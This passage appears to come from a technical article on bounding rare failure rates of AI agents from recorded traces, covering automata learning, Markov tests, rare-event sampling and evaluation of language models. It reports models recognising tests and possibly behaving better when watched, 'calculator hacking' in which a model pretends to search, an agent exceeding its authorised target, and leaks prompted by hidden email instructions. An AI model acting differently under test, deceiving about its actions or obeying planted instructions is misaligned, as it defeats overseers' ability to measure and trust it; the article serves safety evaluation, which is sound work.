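The tolerance depends on the number of visits, and the smaller of the two numbers has most of the influence. At $\alpha = 0.05$:

| Visits to one history | Visits to the other | ALERGIA merges if the rates differ by less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.086 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 10,000 | any amount |

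A history with a single visit passes the test against any other, because the test then allows any difference up to 1, the largest possible between two frequencies. Mao and colleagues' version also treats a history with no recorded continuation as compatible with every other history.

For the third row, suppose the agent sent the result outside in 4 of the 20 confidential runs and in none of the 10,000 public ones. The difference between the two rates, 0.2 and 0, is within the tolerance, so ALERGIA merges the histories. In the merged state, the probability of sending the result outside is 4/10,020, or about 0.0004. Since only 20 of the 10,020 runs involve a confidential file, the model's leak probability is about 0.0000008. The recorded leak rate is 0.0004, about 500 times higher, so the merge hides failures that are in the data.

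More data eventually solves this problem, unlike the problem of coarse labels, but it can take a lot. Suppose again that 1% of runs involve a confidential file and that public files never go outside. To separate the histories when 20% of confidential runs leak, the test needs about 56 confidential runs, or 5,600 runs in total. If only 1% leak, it needs about 22,000 confidential runs, or 2.2 million in total.

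According to *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (2012), the merge test's parameter $\alpha$ limits the probability of wrongly refusing to merge two histories that behave alike. That mistake only makes the model larger than necessary. Merging two histories that behave differently is the more serious mistake for safety, and $\alpha$ doesn't limit its probability. Raising $\alpha$ makes the test only slightly stricter. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the tolerance is still 0.19 for two histories with 20 and 10,000 visits.

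The usual way of choosing the parameter also works against rare histories. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* describes running the algorithm with several values and keeping the model with the best Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), a score that rewards fit and penalises size:

$$\text{BIC} = \ln(\text{probability of the data}) - \tfrac{1}{2} \times (\text{number of parameters}) \times \ln N,$$

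where $N$ is the number of observations in the data. In the example with 20 and 10,000 visits, keeping the two drafting states apart raises the first term by 25.3. It also adds one state, which counts as six parameters because there are six possible observations. With about 40,000 observations, the penalty grows by 31.8. The merged model therefore gets the better score, although it is wrong about leaks by a factor of 500.

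Other versions of the test can be even more lenient. In both of their papers, Wang and colleagues set the whole tolerance at $\sqrt{6\varepsilon \ln n_1 / n_1} + \sqrt{6\varepsilon \ln n_2 / n_2}$, where $\varepsilon$ must be greater than 1 to guarantee convergence. Even at $\varepsilon = 1$, the tolerance for 20 and 10,000 visits is 1.02, so a history with 20 visits can merge with any common history that ends in the same observation. In their 2018 paper, Wang and colleagues also propose a genetic algorithm, which tries many ways of merging and keeps the best. It starts with one state per observation, which is the merge that hid the leak, and adds states only while the best BIC score improves. On one benchmark, it produced 90 states, compared with 2,040 from the ALERGIA-style learner. The smaller model is easier to read, but the score used to select it gives rare histories little weight.

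Researchers have improved the test in other ways, but none of these changes is designed to protect rare histories. *FlexFringe* (2022), a toolkit for learning automata, offers a single test for a whole merge, because ALERGIA's many separate tests can block merges that should go ahead. Some implementations pool the data from merged states to give later tests more data. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) notes that pooling breaks the test's assumption of independent samples, though Mao and colleagues found only minor differences between results with and without it.

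The problem is serious for small collections of traces. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues see ALERGIA's ability to infer hidden states from the recordings as an advantage, because their categories then need not have the Markov property themselves. But they learn each model from 20 runs. If half of the runs begin one way and half another, each history has ten visits, and at $\alpha = 0.05$ the test keeps the two histories apart only if some rate differs between them by at least 0.86. A test this coarse may be enough to summarise an agent's main strategy, which is their aim, but it would rarely separate a dangerous history from a harmless one.

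Bad merges also seem to occur in practice. One benchmark in the 2018 study was a protocol by which computers elect a leader, and the learned models were used to estimate the probability that the election succeeds within a given number of rounds. The true probability jumps twice as the number of rounds increases, but the learned models gave a smooth curve that was far from the truth at three, four and five rounds. Counting outcomes in runs of the system gave the right values. Wang and colleagues suspect that the learner merged states from which the election can succeed with states from which it can't.

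### Testing the Markov property

An analyst who has chosen the states can test whether history still matters. The standard way is to compare a first-order chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one, with a second-order chain, in which it also depends on the state before. Let $n_{ijk}$ be the number of times the traces go from $i$ to $j$ to $k$, let $n_{ij}$ be the number of times they go from $i$ to $j$ and then take another step, and let $\hat p_{jk}$ be the fitted probability of going from $j$ to $k$. If the first-order chain is right, $n_{ijk}$ should be close to $n_{ij}\,\hat p_{jk}$. The chi-squared statistic adds up the discrepancies:

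$$X^2 = \sum_{i,j,k} \frac{(n_{ijk} - n_{ij}\,\hat p_{jk})^2}{n_{ij}\,\hat p_{jk}}.$$

A value too large to be plausible as chance means that the state before matters.

The test works very well for the original confidential-file agent. Applied only to what happens after Drafting, it gives a statistic of 10,000 for 10,000 runs, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The test can also be much more sensitive than ALERGIA's. With 4 leaks in 20 confidential runs and none in 10,000 public ones, ALERGIA merges the histories, even though the probability of all four leaks falling among those 20 runs by chance is about 1 in 90 billion.

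However, the chi-squared approximation is unreliable when expected counts are small, so a common rule of thumb is to combine categories until each expected count is at least 5. The expected number of leaks in those 20 confidential runs is only 0.008. An analyst who follows the rule by pooling rare histories discards the evidence. An exact test, such as Fisher's, avoids this problem.

The test has little power when a history is rare and the difference in behaviour is smaller. Suppose the agent sends 20% of results outside after a public file, for legitimate reasons, and 30% after a confidential one. With 20 confidential runs and plenty of public ones, the test misses the difference about three times in four. If a history occurs once in 1,000 runs, a batch of 1,000 has a 37% chance of not containing it.

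Testing the whole chain at once makes this worse. For a chain with 20 states in which every transition is possible, the statistic averages about 7,220 by chance and becomes significant only at about 7,420. If a transition has a probability of 30% instead of 20% after one unusual history, 20 visits to that history raise the statistic by one or two on average. The analyst would do better to choose the histories that matter for safety and test each separately.

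A second-order test also looks back only one extra step. If the agent always takes notes between reading the file and drafting, the state before Drafting is "taking notes" in every run, so the second-order chain shows no effect of history, however many runs there are. A third-order chain would detect the effect, unless the agent added another step in between. The flag "has read confidential data" works however many steps separate reading from drafting.

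Some methods use the data to choose how far to look back. Wang and colleagues describe one for systems that nobody can restart, so the analyst has only a single long recording. The program considers a longer history only if its share of the recording exceeds a threshold, and keeps it only if the gain in prediction, multiplied by that share, is large enough. If the confidential-file runs were joined into one recording, "confidential, drafting" would occur at one position in 400. With a threshold of 0.01, the program would never consider it, although it completely determines what the agent does next. For the water treatment plant mentioned earlier, the learned models of three sensors needed only the latest reading. That is reasonable for readings that change slowly, but it is little evidence about a rare sequence of events that ends in a failure.

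### Refining the model from counterexamples

Another way to choose states, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), is to start with very few and split them when the model gives a wrong answer. A checker searches the coarse model for a violation of the safety property. If it finds one, the analyst or a program tests whether the system can reproduce it. The search ends if the system can. Otherwise the violation is spurious, which means that some state merges situations that should be separate, so the program splits that state and the checker tries again.

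CEGAR is reliable when the coarse model is an over-approximation, because a "safe" answer in any round then also holds for the system. Chadha and Viswanathan build such a model for MDPs by keeping each original state's transition probabilities as a separate choice in the merged state, instead of averaging them. For the confidential-file agent, merging the two drafting situations this way would give a state with two choices, one that always sends outside and one that always sends inside. The worst-case leak probability is then 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, which is correct even before any refinement. But building this model requires the detailed system's transition probabilities, which someone with only traces doesn't know.

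In a 2016 paper, Wang, Sun and colleagues adapted the idea to traces with a method called LAR (learning, abstraction and refinement). LAR takes a set of traces and a requirement of the form "the probability of reaching a bad state is at most $r$". It first describes each state using only the predicates in the requirement, and an ALERGIA-style algorithm learns a Markov chain from the resulting traces. If the chain meets the requirement, LAR reports success and returns the chain. If not, the checker produces a counterexample, which is a set of paths whose combined probability in the chain exceeds $r$. LAR then runs the system again, as often as necessary, to test whether those paths really are that likely.

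If they are not, LAR finds the transition whose probability in the model most exceeds its frequency in the traces. It then trains a simple classifier to separate the detailed situations from which the system took that transition from those from which it did not. The classifier's rule becomes a new predicate. In the anonymous browsing example, the rule separated the final round of the protocol from earlier ones, which provided the missing state for runs that can no longer fail. The model needed only six states, and its estimate fell from 1 to 0.155, close to the true value of 0.146.

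LAR reached the right verdict on all the benchmarks, whereas two methods without refinement failed on about half. Its probability estimates were less reliable. In one case, the final model gave an event a probability of 0.146 when the true value was 0.270. This did not affect the verdict, because the experiment set $r$ at 20% above the true value. But Wang and colleagues suggest reusing the learned models for further analysis, and checking this one against a limit of 0.2 would give the wrong answer.

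The deeper problem is that refinement begins only when the model looks unsafe. Suppose such a loop starts from the first chain for the confidential-file agent, with a limit of 0.005 on the leak probability. The chain's leak probability is 0.0001, so it meets the limit in the first round and produces no counterexample. The loop therefore never splits Drafting, and it reports success for an agent that leaks in 1% of runs.

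When LAR does refine the model, it looks only for transitions that are too likely in the model, not for ones that are too unlikely, so its corrections are aimed at making the model look safer. An analyst can also run the comparison in the other direction and split states wherever the traces contain more dangerous behaviour than the model predicts. This would catch the confidential-file leak, but not a failure that is also missing from the traces.

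Wang and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They put "verifying" in quotation marks in their title, assume that the logs capture enough of the system's behaviour, and describe the final chain as a proof obligation, meaning that the requirement holds if the chain is correct. They also prove that with unlimited traces a "safe" verdict is right, but the proof relies on the learner converging to the true chain. They warn in their 2018 paper that this may not happen once predicates have simplified the traces.

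Analysts can use refinement to search for hidden behaviour when they have access to more than traces. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) builds a Markov chain from a neural network that produces sequences one symbol at a time. To keep the chain small, the method prunes unlikely continuations but sends their probability to a separate state instead of discarding it. The probability of reaching that state is an upper limit on how much unsafe behaviour the pruning could have hidden. In each round, the program restores the pruned continuations that contribute most to this probability, and it stops when the total falls below a target or the budget runs out. This works because the network supplies a probability for every possible next symbol, including those it has never produced, whereas traces contain only the steps the system took.

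## Collecting traces when failures are rare

Even a well-chosen set of states can't represent a failure that never occurs in the traces. Suppose the office agent had still opened a sensitive file in 200 of its 1,000 runs, but none had ended in a leak. The fitted probability of a leak would be zero, as was the fitted probability of the rarest event in Wang and colleagues' benchmarks.

### What zero leaks in 1,000 runs means

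If the true leak probability is $p$, then $n$ independent runs contain no leak with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003.$$

A batch of 1,000 runs without a leak is compatible with any leak rate from zero to about 3,000 in a million runs. If the agent leaked more often than that, over 95% of such batches would contain a leak. For large $n$, the upper limit after $n$ runs without a leak is close to $3/n$, so a company that tolerates one leak in a million runs needs about 3 million runs without one.

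Using the chain to bound the dangerous step on its own does not tighten the limit for a whole run, because it relies on the same 200 file openings as the original calculation. No leak in those openings gives an upper limit of $1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 0.015$ for that step. The agent opens a sensitive file in a fifth of runs, so the limit for a whole run is 0.2 × 0.015 = 0.003, the same as the analyst's original limit.

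The structure does help if the analyst can test the dangerous step separately and often. Suppose they start the agent 10,000 times with a sensitive file already open, and it never leaks. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, they use a 97.5% upper limit for each step. The limit is 0.226 for opening a file, based on the original 1,000 runs, and 0.00037 for leaking once it is open. The leak probability is then at most 0.226 × 0.00037 ≈ 0.00008. Establishing the same limit directly would take about 36,000 full runs without a leak.

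This works only if the 10,000 starting situations resemble those the agent reaches on its own. If the analyst always has an employee ask for the file, the test leaves out every case where a hidden instruction in an email led the agent to open the file. A component like the mail gateway is easier to test this way, because the analyst can feed it millions of messages without running the agent.

AI developers regularly report that a failure occurred in 0% of test cases. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a study that found no cases of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs, a result consistent with a true rate of up to about one in 930. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, in a test where the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48%. That is a large improvement, but the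 0% means little without the number of cases. If there were no failures in 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, compared with 0.03% for 10,000 cases.

### How much behaviour the traces have missed

The limit of 0.003 applies to one failure that the analyst has named and can detect. The Good-Turing estimate covers all behaviour missing from the traces, including behaviour that nobody has thought of. It uses the number of behaviours that occurred only once in the traces.

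Suppose the analyst models the office agent with a finer set of states and finds 12 transitions that each occurred in exactly one of the 1,000 runs. If the analyst compares each run with the other 999, a transition counts as new when no other run contains it. This gives 12 new transitions across the 1,000 comparisons, or 0.012 per run. The next run should therefore contain about 0.012 new transitions on average, which is roughly one new transition every 83 runs.

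A single run can contain several new transitions, so the probability that the next run contains any is at most 0.012. If every leak would show up as a new transition, the leak probability is also at most 0.012. This is a weaker result than 0.003, and it is an estimate, not a limit with a stated confidence. But it also covers failures that the analyst has no detector for, as long as they involve a new transition.

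Counting individual transitions misses failures that combine familiar transitions in a new order. In the first chain for the confidential-file agent, "drafting" followed by "sent outside" is an ordinary step, and it is dangerous only after a confidential file. An analyst who suspects this can count sequences of two or three transitions instead. The analyst also has to count before cleaning the data, because removing transitions that occur only once, as Cho and colleagues do, would lower the estimate from 0.012 to roughly zero.

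Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought the method to software testing from ecology. Ecologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they capture will belong to an unrecorded species. In Böhme's example, a fuzzer (a program that feeds random inputs to another program) tested a library for reading images, and each distinct path through the code counted as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 447 in 63.6 million, or 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was 8 in 10 million. The library had not crashed, and a crash would have counted as a new species, so these figures were also upper bounds on the chance that the next input would cause a crash.

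The estimate assumes that the next input comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Böhme's fuzzer violates this assumption because it builds new inputs from earlier ones that produced interesting behaviour. Ten minutes into the test, a related forecast was that the fuzzer would cover 71.7% of the code five minutes later, but it covered 83.3%. Most of the longer-range forecasts were within one percentage point. An office agent that remembers earlier runs would cause a similar problem.

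### Splitting the path to a failure into stages

Observing a rare failure by collecting more runs of the same kind takes many runs. Importance splitting instead breaks the path to the failure into stages that are each fairly common. *Rare Event Simulation with Importance Splitting for Statistical Model Checking* (Jegourel, 2013) adapts this method to temporal logic.

Suppose a leak requires the agent to open a sensitive file, copy text from it into a draft, address the draft to an outsider and send it. Suppose also that a tenth of the runs that complete one stage go on to complete the next, so the leak probability is $0.1^4 = 0.0001$. The analyst proceeds as follows:

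1. Run the agent 1,000 times and save a snapshot of each run that reaches the first stage. About 100 will.
2. Start 1,000 new runs from snapshots picked at random, and save those that reach the second stage.
3. Do the same for the third and fourth stages.
4. Multiply the four success fractions.

This takes 4,000 partial runs. If $\gamma_k$ is the success fraction at stage $k$ and each stage has $N$ runs, the relative standard error is at best

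$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k \frac{1-\gamma_k}{\gamma_k}} = \sqrt{\frac{4 \times 9}{1{,}000}} \approx 19\%.$$

The real error is somewhat larger, because runs that start from the same snapshot resemble each other. Still, 4,000 ordinary runs would do much worse, since two in three such batches would contain no leak. In one of Jegourel's examples, with 150 processes competing for shared resources, splitting was between 800 and 5,000 times faster than plain sampling.

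The method has two requirements that are hard to meet for an agent. The analyst must be able to restart the system from a saved situation, which for the office agent includes the mailbox, the files and the conversation so far. Every failure must also pass through the chosen stages. If the agent can leak a file by forwarding it unopened, the estimate omits those leaks, however many runs the analyst does.

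Some versions replace fixed stages with a score for how close a run is to failure. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) derives this score automatically for systems with timers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) derives it from a language model's internal activations, and periodically moves sampling effort to the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in the rare event.

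### Changing the probabilities and correcting for it

Importance sampling makes the failure more likely and then weights the results to compensate. Take the original office chain, in which the agent opens a file with probability 0.2 and then leaks with probability 0.01. The analyst raises both probabilities to 0.5, so a quarter of simulated runs leak. Each run starts with a weight of 1. At every step, the program multiplies the weight by the original probability of that step divided by the altered one. A run that leaks ends with the weight

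$$\frac{0.2}{0.5} \times \frac{0.01}{0.5} = 0.008.$$

Runs without a leak count as zero, so the average over all runs is about 0.25 × 0.008 = 0.002. This is the correct answer, and a few hundred simulated runs are enough to get close to it.

Choosing good altered probabilities is difficult. The method in *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* improves them round by round, but its first round must already produce a few failures. (For slow simulators, a neural surrogate can help with the search.)

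A more serious difficulty is that the weights depend on the original probabilities, which an analyst with a learned chain has only estimated. *Importance Sampling of Interval Markov Chains* (Jegourel, Wang and Sun, 2019) illustrates the problem with a chain of four states. A run moves from the start to a middle state with probability $a$, and from there to failure with probability $c$; otherwise it returns from the middle state to the start or ends safely. With $a = 0.0001$ and $c = 0.05$, the true failure probability is about 0.000005. Suppose the learned values are $a = 0.0003$ and $c = 0.0498$. The best possible altered probabilities for the learned chain make every simulated run fail with the same weight, about 0.000015. Because the results don't vary, the confidence interval has zero width. The estimate is exact for the learned chain but nearly three times the true value.

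The interval measures only how much the simulation results vary, not how far the learned chain is from the system. More simulation can't reduce that difference because it collects no data from the system. If the traces contained no leak, the learned leak probability is zero, so every simulated leak has weight zero. Importance sampling then returns zero with an interval of width zero, which looks much more certain than the limit of 0.003 from plain counting.

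Jegourel and colleagues therefore use an interval Markov chain and search all chains within its ranges for the lowest and highest results. In the four-state example, the new interval went from about 0.0000025 to 0.000027 and contained the true value in all 100 repetitions. In a repair model with 125 states, an error of only 0.5% in one learned failure rate meant that the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value in 27% of repetitions. The new intervals contained it in 75%, which is still short of 95%. For a chain learned from the logs of a water treatment plant, some of the ordinary 99% intervals did not overlap, so at least one of them was wrong about the learned chain itself.

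### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Language models are easier to handle in one respect, because an analyst with access to their token probabilities can calculate the importance weights from the system itself.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five safety-trained models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when asked once, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. To estimate the rate of harmful answers with fewer samples, they adjusted each model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then weighted those answers by their probability under the original model. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. The comparison left out questions with no harmful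 answer in 10,000 tries, so it provides little evidence of how accurate the method is for much lower rates.

Reichherzer and colleagues instead extrapolate from a modified model that fails often. They compare a model's token probabilities before and after safety training, then shift the model in the opposite direction, past its state before safety training, until failures are common. In their main example, a failure is code that compares secret tokens insecurely. One batch of 1,024 runs from the modified model contained 124 failures. They use this failure rate and the failures' token probabilities to estimate how quickly the rate falls as the model is shifted back towards its safety-trained state. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct counting.

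The extrapolation assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate keeps falling at the same pace, a pattern supported by observation but not by proof. Weighting avoids that assumption, but its estimate can be far off when failures take several forms and the modified model doesn't reproduce all of them. Weighting was more accurate for short pieces of code, where the failure took one form, but extrapolation avoided the largest errors for longer functions with several kinds of failure.

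Both methods estimate how often a model fails on given prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ask how bad the worst prompt will be when a model receives far more of them than its developer tested. For each test prompt, they measure the probability $p$ that the model shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with record floods and similar events, suggests that for high scores

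$$\log \frac{1}{n} \approx a\psi + b,$$

where $1/n$ is the fraction of prompts that score above $\psi$. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger $n$.

They tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous error because it understates the risk. A simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, but in a smaller test that counted any answer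 containing a key word, the average error was a factor of 1.5.

A line fitted to ten points is sensitive to which prompts are in the test, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the prompts change. Results from Angell and colleagues suggest that such changes could matter. They had another model reword each harmful question 25 times without trying to make it more likely to elicit a harmful answer. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

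None of this work yet covers an office agent. Angell and colleagues studied single answers from models that don't reason before responding, and noted that longer conversations would require a simulated user. The agent's language model gives probabilities for the words it generates, but there is no similar source of probabilities for the emails the agent will receive.

### Traces from the wrong users, tools or version

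The limit of 0.003 for the office agent applies only to requests like those in the recordings. Suppose that in use, one request in 100 comes with a hostile email, and the agent obeys half of these emails. The leak rate is then at least 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, even though the original calculation was correct.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had the new model write one instead. They compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies with the rates after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error across several releases of a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as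 a calculator while pretending to search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

Williams and colleagues separated the causes by repeating the exercise with conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one, such as in how tools behaved. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An analyst who records an agent working with imitation tools should therefore suspect the tools at least as much as the choice of requests.

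Traces also go out of date when the model changes. Eleven of the 20 rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so traces from the previous model could not have contained it.

The Good-Turing estimate is a simple check for such changes. Applied to the office agent's original traces, it predicts about 0.012 new transitions per run, or 6 in 500 fresh runs. If 500 runs from actual use contain 50 transitions that the learned model lacks, the traces no longer represent the system. The check can't detect a change in how often familiar transitions occur, so the analyst should compare those frequencies too.

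### Systems that recognise a test

A system may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Suppose, as a worst case, that the office agent recognises a fraction $q$ of the test runs as tests and never leaks in those. The 1,000 clean runs then show only that its leak probability in normal use is at most $0.003/(1-q)$. If it recognises 90% of the runs, this limit is 0.03. If it recognises all of them, the runs set no limit, and recording more of the same kind doesn't help.

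Current models can recognise most conventional tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, across types, compared with 5.38% of those from real use. Often the format, such as an exam-style question, revealed that it was a test. The model can therefore tell the difference when asked, but these figures don't measure whether it acts on that difference. It less often remarked unprompted that it was being tested for alignment, but still did so in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in the two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in real use.

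Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Counting such remarks misses cases in which a model recognises a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an analysis of the model's internal activations. In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite, the analysis found signs that the model considered it might be in a test. After publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings and should be considered alongside the findings on test recognition.

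Replaying real conversations largely removes the clues that the model is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones. But this method is poor at finding rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, which is importance sampling applied to the requests. They add that even this could miss failures that depend on a new tool, because the old conversations may give the model little reason to use it.

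## Estimating the probabilities and bounding the error

Once the analyst has chosen the states and collected the traces, fitting a Markov chain takes a few lines of code. Working out how far a reachability probability computed from the chain could be from the truth is harder. An error in one transition probability may barely change the result or may make it meaningless, and the analyst can't tell which from the size of the error alone.

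### Frequencies and smoothing

The frequency estimator described earlier is $n(s,s')/n(s)$, the fraction of recorded steps out of state $s$ that went to $s'$. It gives probability zero to any transition that doesn't occur in the traces, and a single zero can completely change the result of the analysis. For example, an agent that runs indefinitely and leaks a file with probability 0.0001 at every step will eventually leak one with probability 1, but if the traces contain no leak, the probability of an eventual leak in the fitted chain is 0.

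Smoothing avoids such zeros by adding a small count $\alpha$ to every possible transition. If $s$ has $k_s$ possible successors, the estimate becomes

$$\hat P_\alpha(s,s') = \frac{n(s,s')+\alpha}{n(s)+k_s\,\alpha}.$$

Suppose a state has four possible successors, and the traces visit it 30 times without reaching two of them. Adding 1 to each successor's count gives each unseen successor a probability of 1/34, or about 3%. This figure depends on the smoothing method, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the same traces would give 0.3%. The true probability could be zero or one in a million, and 30 visits show only that it is probably below 10%.

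The choice of $\alpha$ can determine whether an agent passes. In the earlier example, the office agent opened a sensitive file in 200 of 1,000 runs and never leaked one. Smoothing gives a leak probability of about 0.00001 with $\alpha = 0.01$, 0.001 with $\alpha = 1$, and 0.009 with $\alpha = 10$. The company's limit is 0.005, so on the same evidence the agent passes with the two smaller values of $\alpha$ and fails with the largest.

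Smoothing also requires a list of possible successors. If the list omits a step, such as forwarding a file unopened, that step keeps probability zero however large $\alpha$ is. If the list includes a step that an access rule blocks, smoothing creates a path that the system can't follow. The added counts matter less as visits to a state accumulate, but a rarely visited state may never get enough visits to outweigh them.

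### When the fitted chain only repeats the raw count

Reliability engineers often ask how likely a system is to fail before it returns to its starting state. *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains* (Bazille, Genest and colleagues, 2020) proves that the fitted chain's probability of this event is exactly the fraction of traces that ended in failure. This holds whenever every trace begins in the starting state and ends in either failure or a return to that state.

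Their proof constructs a second set of traces with the same transition frequencies, in which earlier history has no influence. There is also a shorter argument, based on the balance of transition counts. A trace that enters an intermediate state must also leave it, so entries and exits are equal, and both are $n(s)$. Let $n$ be the number of traces, and let $v_s = n(s)/n$ be the average number of visits to $s$ per trace. Then for every intermediate state $s'$,

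$$\sum_s v_s\,\hat P(s,s') = \sum_s \frac{n(s)}{n}\cdot\frac{n(s,s')}{n(s)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_s n(s,s') = \frac{n(s')}{n} = v_{s'}.$$

These are the equations that determine the expected numbers of visits in the fitted chain, so the recorded averages are the chain's own expected visits. To get its failure probability, multiply the visits to each state by the probability of failing in the next step and add up:

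$$\sum_s v_s\,\hat P(s,\textit{fail}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_s n(s,\textit{fail}) = \frac{\text{number of failed traces}}{n}.$$

The argument does not rely on the Markov property, so even a poor state abstraction reproduces the raw failure frequency, provided that failure and restart remain separate outcomes. The anonymous browsing model described earlier would have reproduced the recorded failure frequency if it had included a state for finished runs.

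For other questions, the chain and the traces can disagree. Suppose an agent produces 100 runs of three kinds:

```
60 runs:  Start --> Search --> Finish
30 runs:  Start --> Search --> Open file --> Search --> Finish
10 runs:  Start --> Search --> Open file --> Leak
```

The runs leave Search 130 times, 40 of them to Open file. They leave Open file 40 times, 10 of them to Leak. If $x$ is the probability of a leak from Search, then

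$$x = \tfrac{40}{130}\left(\tfrac{10}{40} + \tfrac{30}{40}\,x\right),$$

which gives $x = 0.1$. This matches the 10 leaks in 100 runs, as it must.

| Question | Recorded runs | Fitted chain |
|---|---|---|
| How many runs leak? | 10% | 10% |
| How many runs leak within three steps? | 10% | 7.7% |
| Once a file is open, how many runs go on to leak? | 25% | 32.5% |
| How many runs open a second file? | 0% | 7.1% |

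The chain differs because it lets the agent go back to Search and open another file, which no recorded run did. If the agent has the Markov property, such runs are missing by chance, and the chain's figures may be better because they pool data from all visits to a state. If the agent never opens a second file, the chain's last three answers are wrong, and more traces won't correct them.

For the failure question itself, the chain needs exactly as much data as plain counting. A PAC guarantee (short for "probably approximately correct") means that the error is at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence at least $1-\delta$. A standard bound for counting, named after Okamoto and a special case of Hoeffding's inequality, is

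$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

Estimating a probability to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence takes about 38,000 runs. Bazille and colleagues use a rule that stops earlier when the probability is close to 0 or 1. On two families of benchmarks, including one model with ten billion states, it needed 506 runs. A company that only needs to know whether the probability is above a given limit can use a test that needed 219.

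### How a small error becomes a large one

Errors can grow when a run may stay in the same state for a long time. Bazille and colleagues give an example with three states. A system that is running either crashes with probability $\tau$ at each step, stops safely with the same probability $\tau$, or keeps running. (The names of the states are added here for illustration.) Let $\tau$ be 0.0001, and suppose that the learned chain gets two of the transitions wrong by 0.00009:

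| Step from Running | System | Learned chain |
|---|---|---|
| To Crash | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| To Safe stop | 0.0001 | 0.00019 |
| Stay in Running | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| **Probability of ever crashing** | **0.5** | **0.05** |

If $\eta$ is the total of the two errors, here 0.00018, the learned crash probability is $\frac12 - \frac{\eta}{4\tau}$, which is 0.05. The system runs for 5,000 steps on average, and only the step that ends the run affects the outcome. A recording of 12,000 steps therefore contains only two or three relevant steps, and errors of 0.00009 are ordinary with that much data.

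Conditioning measures this sensitivity. Call a state undecided if a run there has not reached the target but still can, and let $U$ be the set of undecided states. The conditioning for $\ell$ steps is the lowest probability, over all undecided states, that the run is decided within $\ell$ steps:

$$\text{Cond}_\ell = \min_{s \in U}\ \Pr\nolimits_s(\text{the run leaves } U \text{ within } \ell \text{ steps}).$$

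A run leaves $U$ by reaching the target or by entering a state from which it can't reach the target. The number $\ell$ is the smallest for which the conditioning is above zero. Low conditioning is bad because a run can stay in $U$ for a long time. In the crash example, $\ell$ is 1 and the conditioning is only 0.0002. In the original office chain, the conditioning is 0.8, because 80% of runs finish straight from Working and an open file always leads to an end state.

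Now take two chains with the same possible transitions. Suppose that for every state, the differences between their outgoing probabilities add up to at most $\eta$. Bazille and colleagues prove that the probabilities of reaching the target then differ by less than

$$\frac{\ell\,\eta}{\text{Cond}_\ell}.$$

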